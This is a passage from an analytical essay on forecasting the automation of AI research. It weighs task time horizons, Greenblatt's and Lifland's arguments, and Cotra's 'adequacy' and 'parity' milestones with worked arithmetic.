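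*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* rejects the extrapolation from time horizons to AI research, arguing that research depends on taste and coming up with ideas, which developers don't know how to train. Between 2019 and 2023, training on internet text improved models at all kinds of tasks. Since then, developers have mostly improved specific skills with selected data and practice tasks, and the essay predicts that the remaining skills will be more specialised and less related to one another.

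Time horizons also differ too much between kinds of task for any one of them to predict when research will be fully automated. In spring 2026, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expected that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks. A ten-year horizon is 500 times METR's November figure of about a working week, which is nine doublings, or 32 months at the current pace. Yet he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. Someone who applied the horizon for easily checked tasks to all research would have expected automation almost immediately.

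Greenblatt's tasks also weaken Lifland's argument, because they show that a project can be very long without being vague. If developers reach long horizons mainly through projects with thorough automatic tests, AI gets little practice at judgement. Lifland's argument would be stronger if AI systems could also finish months-long projects in which nobody had defined success.

One commenter in *comments on ai 2027* objects to forecasting from a list of gaps at all, arguing that people discover new gaps once AI has crossed the original ones. The person who replied says older benchmarks were more obviously far from what real work requires, but concedes that people once thought solving chess would take general intelligence. The forecasters allow for undiscovered gaps in the row for "anything else", where their estimates range from 3 months to nearly 15. The trouble agents had deciding how much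 a failed experiment should count supports the larger allowances, since a list of coding difficulties would not include it.

### Adequacy and parity

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines the ends of the window by what would happen to research if either all the people or all the AI systems disappeared. AI reaches adequacy when research could continue without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people. Cotra's own definition of full automation is stricter than parity, because it requires that firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%.

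These milestones depend on how badly AI does the tasks it hasn't mastered, which the share of tasks automated doesn't measure. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in no time, and people do the rest. Without the AI, research would go a tenth as fast. If AI could do the last 10% of the work at a tenth of people's speed, losing the people would slow research by the same amount, so AI would be on the threshold of parity. To meet Cotra's 25% condition, AI would have to do that work at more than three quarters of people's speed. But if AI couldn't do one essential task at all, it would not have reached even adequacy, however many of the other tasks it could do.

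By the same reasoning, research in Kwa's model could be 99.9% automated without reaching adequacy. People would still do the remaining tasks, and no amount of progress on other tasks could replace that work, so research would stop if they left.

Cotra thought AI had probably not reached adequacy when she wrote, but would not have been shocked if it had. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and then, within another year, a point at which removing people would make research faster. The start of this window would be hard to observe, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just keep it going.
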